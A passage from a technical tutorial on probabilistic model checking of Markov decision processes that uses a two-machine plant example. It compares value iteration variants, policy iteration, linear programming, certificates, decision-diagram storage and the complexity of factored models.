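The upper sequence can get stuck, however. Suppose the operator could also switch the plant off for a step and leave everything unchanged. The Bellman equation then gains the term $x$ on its right-hand side, and every value from 0.690 to 1 solves it, so the upper sequence stays at 1. The cause is an *end component*, a set of states in which some policy can remain forever. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard fix. For a minimum,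 the checker gives end components outside the target the value 0, since a policy can stay in them. For a maximum, it merges each one into a single state and removes the loops. If the merged state has no exit, its value is 0.

After this repair, the two sequences always meet, at least in exact arithmetic, but they may take a long time. If every state can reach an end of the process within $L$ steps under every policy, and $\eta$ is the smallest transition probability, reducing the gap to $\varepsilon$ takes at most $L \cdot \lceil \log_{1-\eta^L} \varepsilon \rceil$ updates. For $L = 20$, $\eta = 1/2$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the bound is about 290 million updates. Kohlen and colleagues note that most models converge far sooner.

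*Optimistic value iteration* saves computation by running only the lower sequence at first. It then picks a candidate upper bound slightly above the result and updates it once. If no value rises, the candidate is a valid upper bound. If any value rises, the algorithm continues iterating and tries a new candidate.

Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* that all these variants need exponentially many updates in the worst case. Their method guesses the values of a few well-chosen states, solves the rest of the model as if the guesses were true, and then uses an update to find out whether each guess was too high or too low. They prove that this needs fewer than exponentially many updates for Markov chains. The practical gains for MDPs were modest. Of 474 benchmark examples, the new method was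 fastest on 86, by an average factor of at least 1.27, and slightly slower than some earlier variant on 83. On the rest, all methods were either very fast or within 10% of one another.

### Solving the equations directly

*Policy iteration* starts with any policy, computes its value in the induced chain, and switches to a better action wherever there is one. The policy of always idling has value $x = 0.10/0.19 \approx 0.526$. Servicing machine 1 once and then returning to idling would give 0.55, so the algorithm switches. The new policy has value 0.690, and no other action improves on it, so the algorithm stops. Each round improves on the last and there are only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so the algorithm always terminates, and its result is exact if the arithmetic is exact.

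Policy iteration can be badly wrong if it uses an approximate solver for the induced chains. Hartmanns and colleagues prove this with an example that offers two actions. The first succeeds with probability 0.1. The second almost always returns to the start, but otherwise succeeds half the time, so repeating it eventually succeeds with probability 0.5. Using the second action once and then the first barely raises the probability above 0.1, and a tiny solver error can hide that gain, in which case policy iteration stops at 0.1.

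*Linear programming* turns the maximum into a set of inequalities. For the plant, it looks for the smallest $x$ with

$$x \ge 0.81x + 0.10, \qquad x \ge 0.855x + 0.10, \qquad x \ge 0.855x + 0.05.$$

These require $x$ to be at least 0.526, 0.690 and 0.345, so the answer is again 0.690. A larger model has one variable for each state and one inequality for each state-action pair, and the program minimises the sum of the variables. Suitable algorithms are guaranteed to solve it in polynomial time, whereas value iteration and policy iteration have no such guarantee.

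Most linear programming solvers also compute with rounded numbers, and they accept solutions that violate the inequalities by a small tolerance. On the chains described above, the commercial solver Gurobi was correct to within 0.01 only up to $n = 18$, Storm's policy iteration up to 20, and the most robust solver up to 34. Beyond these sizes, nearly all of them returned about 1/2 for both the minimum and the maximum. Tightening Gurobi's tolerance from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$ extended its range to 28, but at any tolerance it fails on a long enough chain. Storm's exact engine, which computes with fractions, gave the right answer but took longer.

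### Which algorithm works best in practice

Hartmanns and colleagues compared the algorithms on 80 benchmark instances: 50 from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, 18 grid worlds and 12 models chosen for their end components. They selected these from a larger collection, keeping only instances that took at least one algorithm more than 5 seconds and that at least one algorithm solved within 120 seconds. The task was to compute a probability in 35 instances and an expected reward in the other 45. Each run had four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed by more than 0.1% from a reference value, which was available for 71 instances.

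| Method | Solved, no error found | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration (Storm) | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Ordinary value iteration (mcsta) | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Interval iteration (Storm) | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration (Storm) | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi (Storm) | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Policy iteration, exact (Storm) | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Linear programming, exact, with SoPlex (Storm) | 10 | 0 | 70 |

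Ordinary value iteration was the fastest method overall, but the sound variants, which guarantee the accuracy of their results, were surprisingly close in speed. That guarantee doesn't cover programming errors, however. In mcsta, interval iteration returned 12 wrong answers and optimistic value iteration returned 2. The researchers attribute these errors at least partly to bugs in the code that merges end components.

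In the table, exact policy iteration uses an optimisation that Gurobi does not. The optimisation splits the model into groups of states that can all reach one another and solves the groups nearest the end first. Exact policy iteration solved only 27 instances without this optimisation, and Gurobi solved 60 when it used the optimisation on different hardware with a 10-minute limit.

The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the algorithm. On 200 models from a runtime-monitoring application, with many transitions back to the initial state, ordinary value iteration was wrong on many of them, and policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better. Numbering the states in random order made value iteration two to eight times slower. Hartmanns and colleagues recommend optimistic value iteration as a default and advise anyone with a slow model to try several methods. They tested only flat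 models that fit in memory, so the ranking may differ for models stored as decision diagrams, to which value iteration adapts well.

### Certificates and verified code

The software can be wrong even when the algorithm is right, so researchers have looked for ways to check each answer separately. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) make the model checker output a *certificate*, a list of numbers that a much simpler program can verify.

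To certify an upper bound, the checker supplies one number per state, and the verifier applies a single Bellman update. If no number rises, they are all valid upper bounds, because value iteration from 0 starts below them and no update takes it above them. For example, the claim that $x$ is at most 0.70 in the plant passes because the three actions give 0.667, 0.6985 and 0.6485.

Lower bounds are harder to certify. If the operator can switch the plant off, an update doesn't refute the false claim that $x$ is at least 0.95, because switching off returns the claimed 0.95. The certificate therefore also gives each state a distance to the target, counting only actions whose updated value is at least the claimed value. For 0.95, switching off is the only such action and never leads to the target, so the verifier rejects the claim. A claim of 0.68 passes because servicing machine 1 gives 0.6814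 and can reach the target in one step.

Rounding can invalidate a certificate, because a number wrong in the last digit may fail the test. Chatterjee and colleagues reduced the problem by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and by mixing a little of the old value into each update. Exact policy iteration and this modified interval iteration together certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances. Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as ordinary exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as ordinary interval iteration. The separate verifier, which the researchers proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, usually needed at most 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. For models with more than ten million states, producing the certificate usually exceeded the 15-minute limit.

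Kohlen and colleagues instead proved the solver itself correct. They formalised interval iteration in Isabelle/HOL and refined it step by step into low-level code that uses ordinary floating-point numbers, with the same outward rounding. The theorem guarantees that the two results enclose the true probability whenever the program stops, but not that they are close together, since rounding may prevent that. The verified code was competitive with existing tools when installed in mcsta. The project had practical motives, since published pseudocode for another sound algorithm contained a mistake that affected only one of 78 benchmark models.

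Both guarantees take the flat MDP as given. They do not cover the program that expands a PRISM file into states and transitions, so an error in that step would lead to a certified answer for the wrong model.

### Properties about history

PCTL puts a probability operator in front of every temporal operator, which rules out some simple requirements. Suppose machine 1 must never be down at two consecutive steps. Whether a run violates this depends on the previous state as well as the current one, and the plant's two features do not record the past. The remedy is to add a feature that does:

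```
module monitor
  wasdown : bool init false;
  [idle]      true -> (wasdown'=!m1);
  [service1]  true -> (wasdown'=!m1);
  [service2]  true -> (wasdown'=!m1);
endmodule

label "down_twice" = wasdown & !m1;
```

The new feature has one parent, the current value of `m1`, and its table contains only zeros and ones. The requirement is now an ordinary reachability property. Starting with both machines up, the highest probability of reaching "down_twice" within two steps is 0.1, for an operator who never services machine 1. The lowest is 0.00725, for an operator who services machine 1 at both steps. This is the sum of 0.045 × 0.05, the probability that machine 1 fails and the repair then fails, and 0.005, the probability that both machines fail at once and stay down.

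The monitor is a small *automaton*, a machine with finitely many internal states that reads the run one state at a time. The checker adds the automaton's state to the model as another feature and computes the probability of reaching a combined state that signals a violation. This construction works for any property whose violations an automaton can recognise. A policy for the enlarged model may depend on the new feature, which gives it exactly the memory that the property requires. Some bounded properties also require a step count, which is added as a feature in the same way.

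No finite part of a run can settle a requirement about infinite behaviour, such as "machine 1 gets repaired again and again". Modellers usually write these requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which lets one temporal operator directly follow another. To check one, the checker first looks for end components of the enlarged model in which a policy can satisfy the requirement for ever, then computes the probability of reaching one of them. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends certificates to this class of properties.

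The factored description grows only by the automaton's table, but the number of flat states can be multiplied by the number of automaton states, which can be enormous for a complicated formula. According to the 2022 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, verification takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of an LTL formula.

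## Storing the model as a decision diagram

The algorithms described so far read the transitions from a list and keep one number per state, so their memory use grows with the size of the flat model even if the modeller wrote a factored one. A decision diagram can replace the list and stores identical parts only once. Software can build the diagram from the feature tables without writing out the states.

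### From features to bits

Each node of a binary decision diagram tests one bit, so the features must first be encoded in bits. A machine that is either up or down needs one bit. The office robot's location has five values and needs three bits, which leaves three of the eight codes unused. Miner and Parker's *Symbolic Representations and Analysis of Large Probabilistic Systems* also describes multi-valued diagrams, whose nodes have one branch per value and don't need this encoding.

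A transition involves two copies of every bit, one for the current state and one for the next. In the plant, let $x_1, x_2$ be the current bits of the two machines and $y_1, y_2$ the next ones, with 1 for "up". The matrix for idling is then a function of four bits:

$$f(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2) = P_1(y_1 \mid x_1)\; P_2(y_2 \mid x_1,x_2).$$

For example, $f(1,1,1,0) = 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ is the probability that machine 1 stays up and machine 2 fails. Two more bits are enough to encode the plant's three actions, and setting them to an action's code gives the matrix for that action.

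### One feature table as a diagram

The table for machine 2 under the idle action depends on three bits. As a diagram it has six nodes, A to F, and six different numbers at its ends:

| Node | Bit tested | If up | If down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | machine 1 now | go to B | go to C |
| B | machine 2 now | go to D | go to F |
| C | machine 2 now | go to E | go to F |
| D | machine 2 next | 0.9 | 0.1 |
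| E | machine 2 next | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| F | machine 2 next | 0 | 1 |

The "down" branch from A leads to C, and the "up" branch from C leads to E, which gives 0.7 as the probability that machine 2 stays up while machine 1 is down.

A full tree over three bits would have seven tests and eight ends. The diagram is smaller because a broken machine stays broken whatever its neighbour's state, so B and C can share node F. The software merges any two nodes that test the same bit and have the same branches. It also removes any node whose two branches lead to the same place. The second rule has no effect here, but it would if the diagram tested machine 2's current bit first. The "down" branch would then lead straight to F without testing machine 1, and five nodes would be enough. The software finds the context-specific independence described earlier without the user having to specify it.

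After both reductions, each function has exactly one diagram for a given order of the bits. Diagram packages store each node only once, so they can check whether two functions are equal by comparing the memory addresses of their root nodes.

A diagram that ends only in 0 and 1 is a *binary decision diagram* (BDD), which can represent a set of states by mapping each member to 1 and every other state to 0. A diagram that ends in other numbers is a *multi-terminal binary decision diagram* (MTBDD), or algebraic decision diagram (ADD).

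### Multiplying the tables together

The software builds the matrix for an action by multiplying the diagrams of that action's feature tables. It works down two diagrams at a time, multiplies the numbers at the leaves, and merges identical nodes as it goes, without ever listing the states.

A decision diagram saves no memory for two machines. The idle matrix has nine non-zero entries, while its diagram has 12 tests and nine ends. For 20 machines in a line, the diagram has about 38,000 nodes by direct count, compared with the 3.5 billion non-zero entries mentioned earlier. At the 20 bytes per node and 12 bytes per entry that PRISM used in the early 2000s, the diagram takes less than a megabyte, while the entries take 42 gigabytes.

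Even so, 38,000 nodes is a lot for a model that 20 small tables describe completely. Stored separately, those tables would need fewer than 120 tests. The extra nodes come from multiplying the probabilities. After the bits of the first ten machines, two branches can merge only if the products of the probabilities along them are equal, and 20 machines produce 1,661 different non-zero products. Keeping the diagram split by feature during the computation avoids this but creates other difficulties.

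Hermanns, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2002), in *On the use of MTBDDs for performability analysis and verification*, prove a general bound on the size of the diagram. When two components are combined, the number of states can grow like the product of their sizes, but the diagram grows only like the sum, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of actions, choices and distinct probabilities. In their experience this factor is usually small. Models in which many components move at once with different probabilities are less favourable.

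The saving also depends on building the diagram from the components. Hermanns and colleagues tested this on a server that visits ten stations in turn. The matrix took 18 KB as a diagram built from the components, 1,359 KB as a diagram built from the flat list of transitions, and 1,110 KB as a *sparse matrix*, a plain list of non-zero entries. Numbering the states first and then converting the result to a diagram may therefore produce a diagram larger than the sparse matrix.

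### The order of the bits

The size of a diagram depends heavily on the order in which it tests the bits. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so tools rely on rules of thumb.

The most important rule is to *interleave* current and next bits, testing $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. If an action changes nothing, for example, every next bit must equal the corresponding current bit. An interleaved diagram compares one pair at a time, goes straight to 0 on a mismatch, and has $3n+2$ nodes for $n$ bits. If all the current bits come first, the diagram needs a separate branch for every combination of their values and has $3\cdot2^n-1$ nodes. For 20 bits, that is 62 nodes with interleaving and more than three million without it. Most real actions leave many features unchanged, so parts of this pattern occur in nearly every model. In the 20-machine plant, putting all the current bits first would increase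 the idle matrix from 38,000 nodes to over a million.

The order of the features also affects the diagram's size. Hermanns and colleagues recommend placing features that affect one another close together, and features that affect many others near the top. With 20 stations instead of ten, their polling model has 31 million reachable states. Its diagram had 13,135 nodes with the server's bits at the top and 9,507,435 with them at the bottom.

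Most of this difference appeared only after the tool removed the unreachable states. Before that, the two diagrams had 3,704 and 4,632 nodes. Removing states leaves fewer transitions, but it also breaks up regular patterns that the diagram could share. Merging equivalent states can enlarge a diagram for the same reason.

An arbitrary numbering of the states destroys the patterns. *Symbolic Model Checking of Probabilistic Processes using MTBDDs and the Kronecker Representation* (de Alfaro, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2000) compares two encodings of an MDP with 64,858 states, in which five philosophers around a table compete for shared forks. The diagram had 354,902 nodes when the states were numbered in the order a search found them, but 2,178 when each philosopher's state had its own bits.

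### Searching the graph

Diagrams work well for finding reachable states because the software can handle a whole set of states in one operation. To take one step from a set, it intersects the set with the possible transitions, discards the current bits, and renames the next bits as current ones. It adds the result to the states already found and repeats until the set stops changing. The number of rounds depends on the distance to the farthest reachable state, not on the number of states. In the line of 20 machines, idling once from "all up" can lead to any of the 1,048,576 states, so the search finishes after two rounds, and the diagram for the result is the single end node 1.

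The same operations find the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1. For 30 philosophers, de Alfaro and colleagues stored an MDP with about $7 \times 10^{28}$ reachable states in 22,479 nodes. Building the diagram took four seconds, and checking a property that had to hold with probability 1 took 11 seconds. But finding the reachable states took about 90 minutes, so even a compact diagram can be slow to search.

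End components matter because interval iteration can get stuck in them, but they are harder to find than reachable states. The established diagram-based method, BASIC, divides the graph into groups of states that can all reach one another, deletes every action that might leave its group, and repeats both steps on what remains. Bansal and Singh (2025), in *INTERLEAVE*, noticed that many of these actions could be deleted sooner. Their algorithm picks a state $v$ and computes the set $F$ of all states reachable from it. No path leads out of $F$, so the process cannot return after entering it, and an action that might lead into $F$ from outside cannot belong to an end component. INTERLEAVE deletes such actions before it examines the rest of the graph.

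The plant is an extreme example. If $v$ is "both down", then $F$ contains only that absorbing state, which is an end component by itself. Every action in the other three states can lead to "both down", so the algorithm deletes them all at once and finishes. BASIC would first compute how the three states are connected.

Bansal and Singh implemented the algorithm in Storm and ran it on 368 models from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, with a limit of 240 seconds each. It solved 19 more models than BASIC and was 3.81 times as fast on average on the 149 that both solved. It therefore seems to have solved 168 models, fewer than half. In the worst case, both algorithms need a number of diagram operations that is quadratic in the number of state-action pairs. Newer algorithms with better worst-case bounds were slower than BASIC in an earlier comparison.

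### Multiplying a matrix by a vector

Value iteration has to multiply each action's matrix by the vector of current probabilities. On diagrams, this works by splitting the problem in half repeatedly. The first pair of bits divides the matrix into four quarters and the vector into two halves. For the rows in which machine 1 is up,

$$r_{\text{up}} = M_{\text{up,up}}\, v_{\text{up}} + M_{\text{up,down}}\, v_{\text{down}}.$$

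Take the highest one-step risks calculated earlier. With machine 1 up, they are $v_{\text{up}} = (0.01,\ 0.1)$, where the first number is for machine 2 up and the second for machine 2 down. With machine 1 down, they are $v_{\text{down}} = (0.3,\ 1)$. For the idle action,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.81&0.09\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.01\\0.1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0.01\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.0541\\0.19\end{pmatrix}.$$

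The first entry is the two-step risk of 0.0541 found earlier. In a larger model, the software keeps splitting each quarter this way until only single numbers remain. It skips any quarter that contains only zeros, such as one where a broken machine would have to recover by itself. It also saves the product of each pair of nodes and reuses it if the same submatrix multiplies the same part of the vector again. A final operation takes the maximum or minimum over the action bits. For a minimum, it must exclude the unused fourth code, whose zeros would otherwise count as a risk of 0.

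A decision diagram stores the vector compactly only if the vector has repeated parts, and it usually has few. After a single update, the plant's four states already have four different risks. *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2020) gives the example of a seven-state Markov chain for a network protocol, in which all seven values differ after five updates. In the polling model with ten stations, Hermanns and colleagues found that the vector needed 20,000 nodes after 30 updates, although the model has only 15,360 states, so an ordinary array would have been smaller. Saved products are also of little use when the same parts are rarely multiplied together again. Each update took 13.89 seconds with diagrams, about a thousand times as long as the 0.014 seconds it took with a sparse matrix.

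Gaussian elimination and the simplex method for linear programming suit diagrams even less than value iteration, which leaves the matrix unchanged. Both methods change individual rows, which destroys the regularity that kept the diagram small.

### Combining diagrams with arrays

PRISM's developers responded with a *hybrid engine*, which stores the matrix as a diagram and the vector as an array. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker describe it in *Probabilistic Symbolic Model Checking with PRISM*. Every path from the top of the diagram to a non-zero number represents one matrix entry, so the engine follows all the paths each time it updates the vector. It finds the right places in the array by adding up numbers attached to the nodes along each path. These numbers count only reachable states, so the array needs no room for the others. The engine also replaces the lower part of the diagram with small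 explicit matrices, up to a limit of 1 MB, because following long paths is slow.

The developers compared PRISM's three engines on a 450 MHz workstation with 1 GB of memory. The table shows seconds per update, and a dash means no result.

| Model | States | Diagrams only | Sparse matrix | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, 5 jobs | 2.5 million | – | 2.85 | 3.09 |
| Factory, 7 jobs | 41.6 million | – | – | 61.9 |
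| Self-stabilising ring, 15 processes | 32,768 | 13.2 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Shared coin, 6 processes | 2.4 million | 1.01 | 1.04 | 3.02 |
| Shared coin, 10 processes | 5.2 billion | 8.38 | – | – |

On the factory and the ring, the hybrid engine was about as fast as the sparse one or faster, and it could handle models roughly ten times as large. Both of these models are Markov chains. The only MDP in the comparison was the coin protocol, in which processes flip coins to move a shared counter up or down until they agree on a value. On this protocol, the hybrid engine was about three times slower than either of the other engines at six processes, and at ten it could not store the vector. The engine that used only diagrams handled more than five billion states, because the protocol has few distinct probabilities and its vector stays regular. The protocol's matrix took 291 KB as a diagram and would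 have taken 37 GB as a sparse matrix.

The hardware is long out of date. At eight bytes per state, a vector for five billion states takes about 41 GB, which a large server can now hold. But while a hybrid engine saves memory, it does not reduce the arithmetic, since it still visits every non-zero entry at every update. For the 20-machine plant, the matrix would fit in one megabyte and the vector in about eight megabytes, but each update would involve 3.5 billion entries for the idle action alone.

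*Matrix diagrams*, an alternative used in the tool SMART, place the factors of each probability on the branches and multiply them along the path, so parts of the matrix can share nodes even when their products differ. In a comparison by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a factory model with 11 million states took 12.9 KB as a matrix diagram and 185 KB in the hybrid engine, and the two ran at nearly the same speed. Both sizes are negligible next to the array that stores the vector, so the saving did not raise the limit on model size.

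Hahn and Hartmanns tried to avoid storing the whole vector. Their "symblicit" (symbolic and explicit) method explores the model twice. The program first records in a diagram which states exist and how many predecessors each has. It then lists states explicitly, but removes each one as soon as it has processed all the state's predecessors, and connects those predecessors directly to the state's successors. When it removes a state that loops to itself, it shares out the loop's probability among the state's other transitions. For instance, under "always service machine 1", the state "both up" returns to itself with probability 0.855 and leads to a failure of machine 2 with probability 0.10. Removing the loop raises the second probability to 0.10/0.145 ≈ 0.690, which value iteration earlier approached only gradually. Hahn and Hartmanns report that the method can check very large models with very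 little memory. They explain it for Markov chains and state that it also works for MDPs. Its success depends on the order in which it removes states, because removing a state with many neighbours creates many new transitions.

### What current tools do by default

Storm can store a model as a sparse matrix or as a decision diagram. In their tutorial of March 2026, Volk and colleagues first build the board game Orchard as a sparse matrix. Four trees carry four pieces of fruit each, and a raven starts five steps away. Each round, a die decides whether the players pick a given fruit, the players choose which fruit to pick, or the raven advances. There are 3,120 states in which the game is unfinished and the die is about to be thrown. Each throw has six possible outcomes, and the model stores each outcome as a separate state. With the 629 final states, the model has 3,120 × 7 + 629 = 22,469 states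 and 44,954 transitions.

A separate command, `build_symbolic_model`, produces the same MDP as a diagram with 946 nodes, plus 88 nodes for the set of reachable states. The game is well suited to a diagram because the fruit counts and the raven's position are separate features, each move changes only a few of them, and the only non-zero probabilities are 1/6 and 1. At this size, either version fits easily into memory, so the example demonstrates the compression but not a practical need for it.

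The two main tools have different defaults. In the tutorial, Storm's ordinary build command creates the sparse matrix, and the user has to ask for a diagram. According to Hahn and Hartmanns, PRISM used its hybrid engine by default as of 2020, and its purely diagram-based engine solves only certain large, structured models in reasonable time.

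## Why compact dynamics do not guarantee compact answers

Feature tables describe one step of a process, while a safety property usually covers many. Features that change independently within a step become correlated over several steps, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state depends on combinations of features. This probability may have no short description even when the tables are tiny.

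### How independent machines become correlated

Suppose both machines in the plant are up and the operator always idles. After one step the machines are still independent. Each is down with probability 0.1, so both are down with probability 0.01. After two steps, machine 1 is down with probability 0.19 and machine 2 with probability 0.208. Multiplying these gives 0.0395, but the true probability that both are down is 0.0541. With a limit of 0.05, a verifier who multiplied the separate probabilities would wrongly approve the idle operator.

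The difference comes from the first step. If machine 1 fails then, machine 2 spends the second step beside a broken neighbour and ends up down with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. If machine 1 survives the first step, the figure for machine 2 is only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Multiplication works within each of these cases, but not across them:

$$0.1 \times 0.37 \;+\; 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.19 = 0.0541.$$

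In the line of 20 machines, the correlation spreads by one machine per step. If machine 1 fails at the first step, machine 2 is more likely to fail at the second, which makes machine 3 more likely to fail at the third, and so on. After 20 steps, the two ends of the line are correlated, although no feature has more than two parents.

Value iteration works backwards and has the same problem. The function "machine 20 is down" depends on one feature. One Bellman update under the idle action adds that feature's parents, so the result depends on machines 19 and 20. After 19 updates, it can depend on all 20 machines. Guestrin and colleagues warn that even in trivial factored MDPs, the value function is not guaranteed to keep the model's structure.

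### One diagram per feature

The decision diagrams described so far combine all the feature tables into one matrix, which took about 38,000 nodes for 20 machines. Engineers who verify hardware often keep a separate diagram for each component instead and bring the diagrams into the computation one at a time. *Symbolic Model Checking for Factored Probabilistic Models* (Deininger, Dimitrova and Majumdar, 2016) tested whether this also helps with probabilities.

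Their model checker never builds the full matrix. To update a vector $b$ for the idle plant, it would compute

$$c(x_1,x_2)=\sum_{y_1} P_1(y_1\mid x_1)\sum_{y_2} P_2(y_2\mid x_1,x_2)\; b(y_1,y_2),$$

where $x$ stands for current values and $y$ for next ones. The inner sum removes $y_2$ before the table for machine 1 enters the calculation. Let $b$ hold the highest one-step risks, which are 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. If both machines are up now, the inner sum is 0.019 when machine 1 stays up and 0.37 when it fails. The outer sum is 0.9 × 0.019 + 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.0541, as before. With many features, the program removes each next-step variable as soon as no remaining table mentions it, and it uses the dependency graph to choose a good order.

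The same procedure works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a process reaches a target with probability 1. For these, the diagrams need only the terminal nodes 0 and 1, and "or" replaces addition.

Deininger and colleagues chose four kinds of network that should favour the method, because each component depends on only a few neighbours:

- *Line.* A working computer fails with probability 0.4. A failed one restarts with probability 0.4, but only if the computer before it is up.
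- *Ring.* In Herman's protocol, an odd number of processes pass tokens around until only one token is left. A process with a token sets its bit at random, and the others copy their neighbour's bit.
- *Tree.* A machine can fail only when both machines below it are down. The machines at the bottom are down with probability 0.6 at each step.
- *Grid.* Sensors in a forest sleep, sense, listen or broadcast, and they relay a fire alarm to the edge.

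All four are Markov chains, with no choice of action. To isolate the effect of splitting the matrix, the researchers compared the program with their own single-diagram version, and also with PRISM. Each run had a ten-hour limit.

On yes-or-no properties, the split representation clearly won. The table shows the largest diagram, in nodes, that each version built while checking one.

| Network | One diagram per feature | Single diagram |
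|---|---|---|
| Line, 30 machines | 31 | 89 |
| Ring, 21 processes | 1,730 | 8,810 |
| Tree, 5 levels | 92 | 3,549 |
| Grid, 4 × 4 | 511 | 21,191 |

The split version also handled a six-level tree and a 6 × 6 grid, for which the other version could not build the matrix.

### Where the advantage disappeared

For numerical probabilities, the result depended on the property. With 300 machines in the line, for example, the split version computed the probability that the last one goes down within ten steps, while PRISM ran out of memory, even with 20 GB, before it finished building the model.

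In this model a neighbour affects only restarts, so the other 299 machines are irrelevant until the last machine first fails. The answer is therefore $1-0.6^{10}\approx 0.994$ for a line of any length. A tool that removed irrelevant features beforehand would need to model only the last machine.

The second task on the line was to compute the probability of reaching a state with exactly one machine up, a condition that involves every machine. The largest diagrams were essentially the same size in both versions. The split version was faster but ran out of memory at 23 machines, while the single-diagram version exceeded the time limit at 19. In the ring, the task was to check whether the protocol settles within a given number of steps with probability at least one half. Both versions peaked at 25,179 nodes with 15 processes, and at 400,370 and 401,543 nodes with 19. With 21 processes, the split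 version ran out of memory, whereas PRISM finished after more than 11 hours.

A diagram needs a separate terminal node for each distinct value, and removing a variable does not reduce the number of distinct values. In the plant example, the vector $b$ and the result $c$ each have four distinct values, but the inner sum has six. In one multiplication for the ring with 15 processes, the result had 612 distinct values, but the split version reached 12,362 in an intermediate step, compared with 2,880 for the single-diagram version.

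For the probability that the root of a five-level tree fails within 1,000 steps, the split version's largest diagram was more than 60 times smaller than the unsplit version's. The split version also solved a ten-level tree of 1,023 machines. On the 4 × 4 grid, it peaked at 3,783 nodes, compared with 69,893 for the unsplit version. But the 5 × 5 grid needed 6.7 million nodes, even with the step limit cut from 20 to 5, and the 6 × 6 grid exceeded the time limit.

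Deininger and colleagues conclude that the method does not significantly improve the checking of numerical properties. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, that the method helps when the property concerns a small part of the system but hardly at all when it concerns every component. The experiments give no direct evidence about MDPs, where each update must also take a maximum or minimum over actions.

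### Storing paths instead of values

Later work confirmed this diagnosis and avoided the problem for some Markov chains. *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (Holtzen, Junges and colleagues, 2021) considers factories whose workers go on strike and return to work independently, with different probabilities at each factory. The task is to find the probability that all the factories are on strike simultaneously within ten days.

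Each factory has four transition probabilities, so multiplying one from each of ten factories can give up to $4^{10}$, or about a million, different values. The matrix diagram for ten factories has 1.9 million nodes. The 20-machine plant needed far fewer nodes because its machines share the same few probabilities. Neither Storm nor PRISM got beyond 15 factories within 30 minutes.

Yet some of these questions are trivial. The probability that all the factories go on strike on the first day is $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$. Holtzen and colleagues exploit this by storing the set of paths that reach the target instead of a number for each state. Each node in their diagram tests one random event, each branch has a probability, and every path ends at one of two nodes, "target reached" or "target not reached".

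For the idle plant over two steps, such a diagram first tests whether machine 1 fails at step one:

- If it does, the diagram tests whether machine 2 also fails at step one and, if not, whether it fails at step two with probability 0.3.
- If it does not, the diagram tests whether machine 1 fails at step two. If so, it tests whether machine 2 fails at step one or, with probability 0.1, at step two.

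These are six tests in all. The branches that lead to the target have a total probability of 0.037 + 0.0171 = 0.0541. If a probability changes, the diagram stays the same and only the sum has to be recalculated.

This technique, called *weighted model counting*, adds up the weights of all the assignments that make a logical formula true. AI researchers have long used it to compute probabilities in Bayesian networks. The number of paths grows exponentially (three factories have 8 possible paths over one day and 64 over two), but a diagram can share their common parts. Holtzen and colleagues built Rubicon, a tool that translates PRISM models into a language for such computations. On the factories, Rubicon handled systems with at least ten times as many states as existing tools could. Making the factories depend on one another slowed the existing tools considerably but barely affected Rubicon.

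This revises the 2016 finding, but only to a limited extent. Rubicon requires a step limit and a model without choices. An MDP would first need a fixed policy, because the maximum over policies is not a sum over one set of paths. Rubicon also eventually times out on the factories. Ordinary diagrams can also be competitive on problems from AI. *Bayesian Inference by Symbolic Model Checking* (2020) reports that they competed well with specialised diagrams on small to large Bayesian networks and performed worse only on very large ones.

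Salmani and Derkinderen (2026), in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, formalize the connection between the two fields. They translate any Markov chain without cycles into an *arithmetic circuit*, a graph of additions and multiplications that computes the reachability probability, and they translate some circuits back into chains. The first translation also applies to chains with a step limit, because including the step count in the state removes any cycles. Since the translations preserve structure, conditions known to make counting easy might also identify Markov chains that are easy to check.

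### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Better data structures can't remove the difficulty entirely. Complexity theory measures how the work grows with the size of the input, and the input for a factored model is the short description, not the list of states. Littman and colleagues compare these two kinds of input for the question of whether a process reaches a goal with probability above some threshold. Checking whether a safety requirement fails is the same question, with the unsafe states as the goal and the permitted risk as the threshold.

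| Question | Flat model | Factored model |
|---|---|---|
| Does some policy exceed the threshold, with no step limit? | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| Does some policy exceed it within polynomially many steps? | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a given sequence of actions exceed it? | PL-complete | PP-complete |
| Does a given small plan with loops exceed it? | PL-complete | PSPACE-complete |

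A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and PL is a class inside P. PP contains problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of a huge set of possibilities have some easily checked property. PSPACE allows any amount of time but only polynomial memory, and EXP allows exponential time. Each class in the sequence P, PP, PSPACE, EXP contains the one before it. Researchers have proved that P and EXP differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm can answer the first row's question for every factored MDP. The same is true of the other rows only if the classes differ, as most researchers believe.

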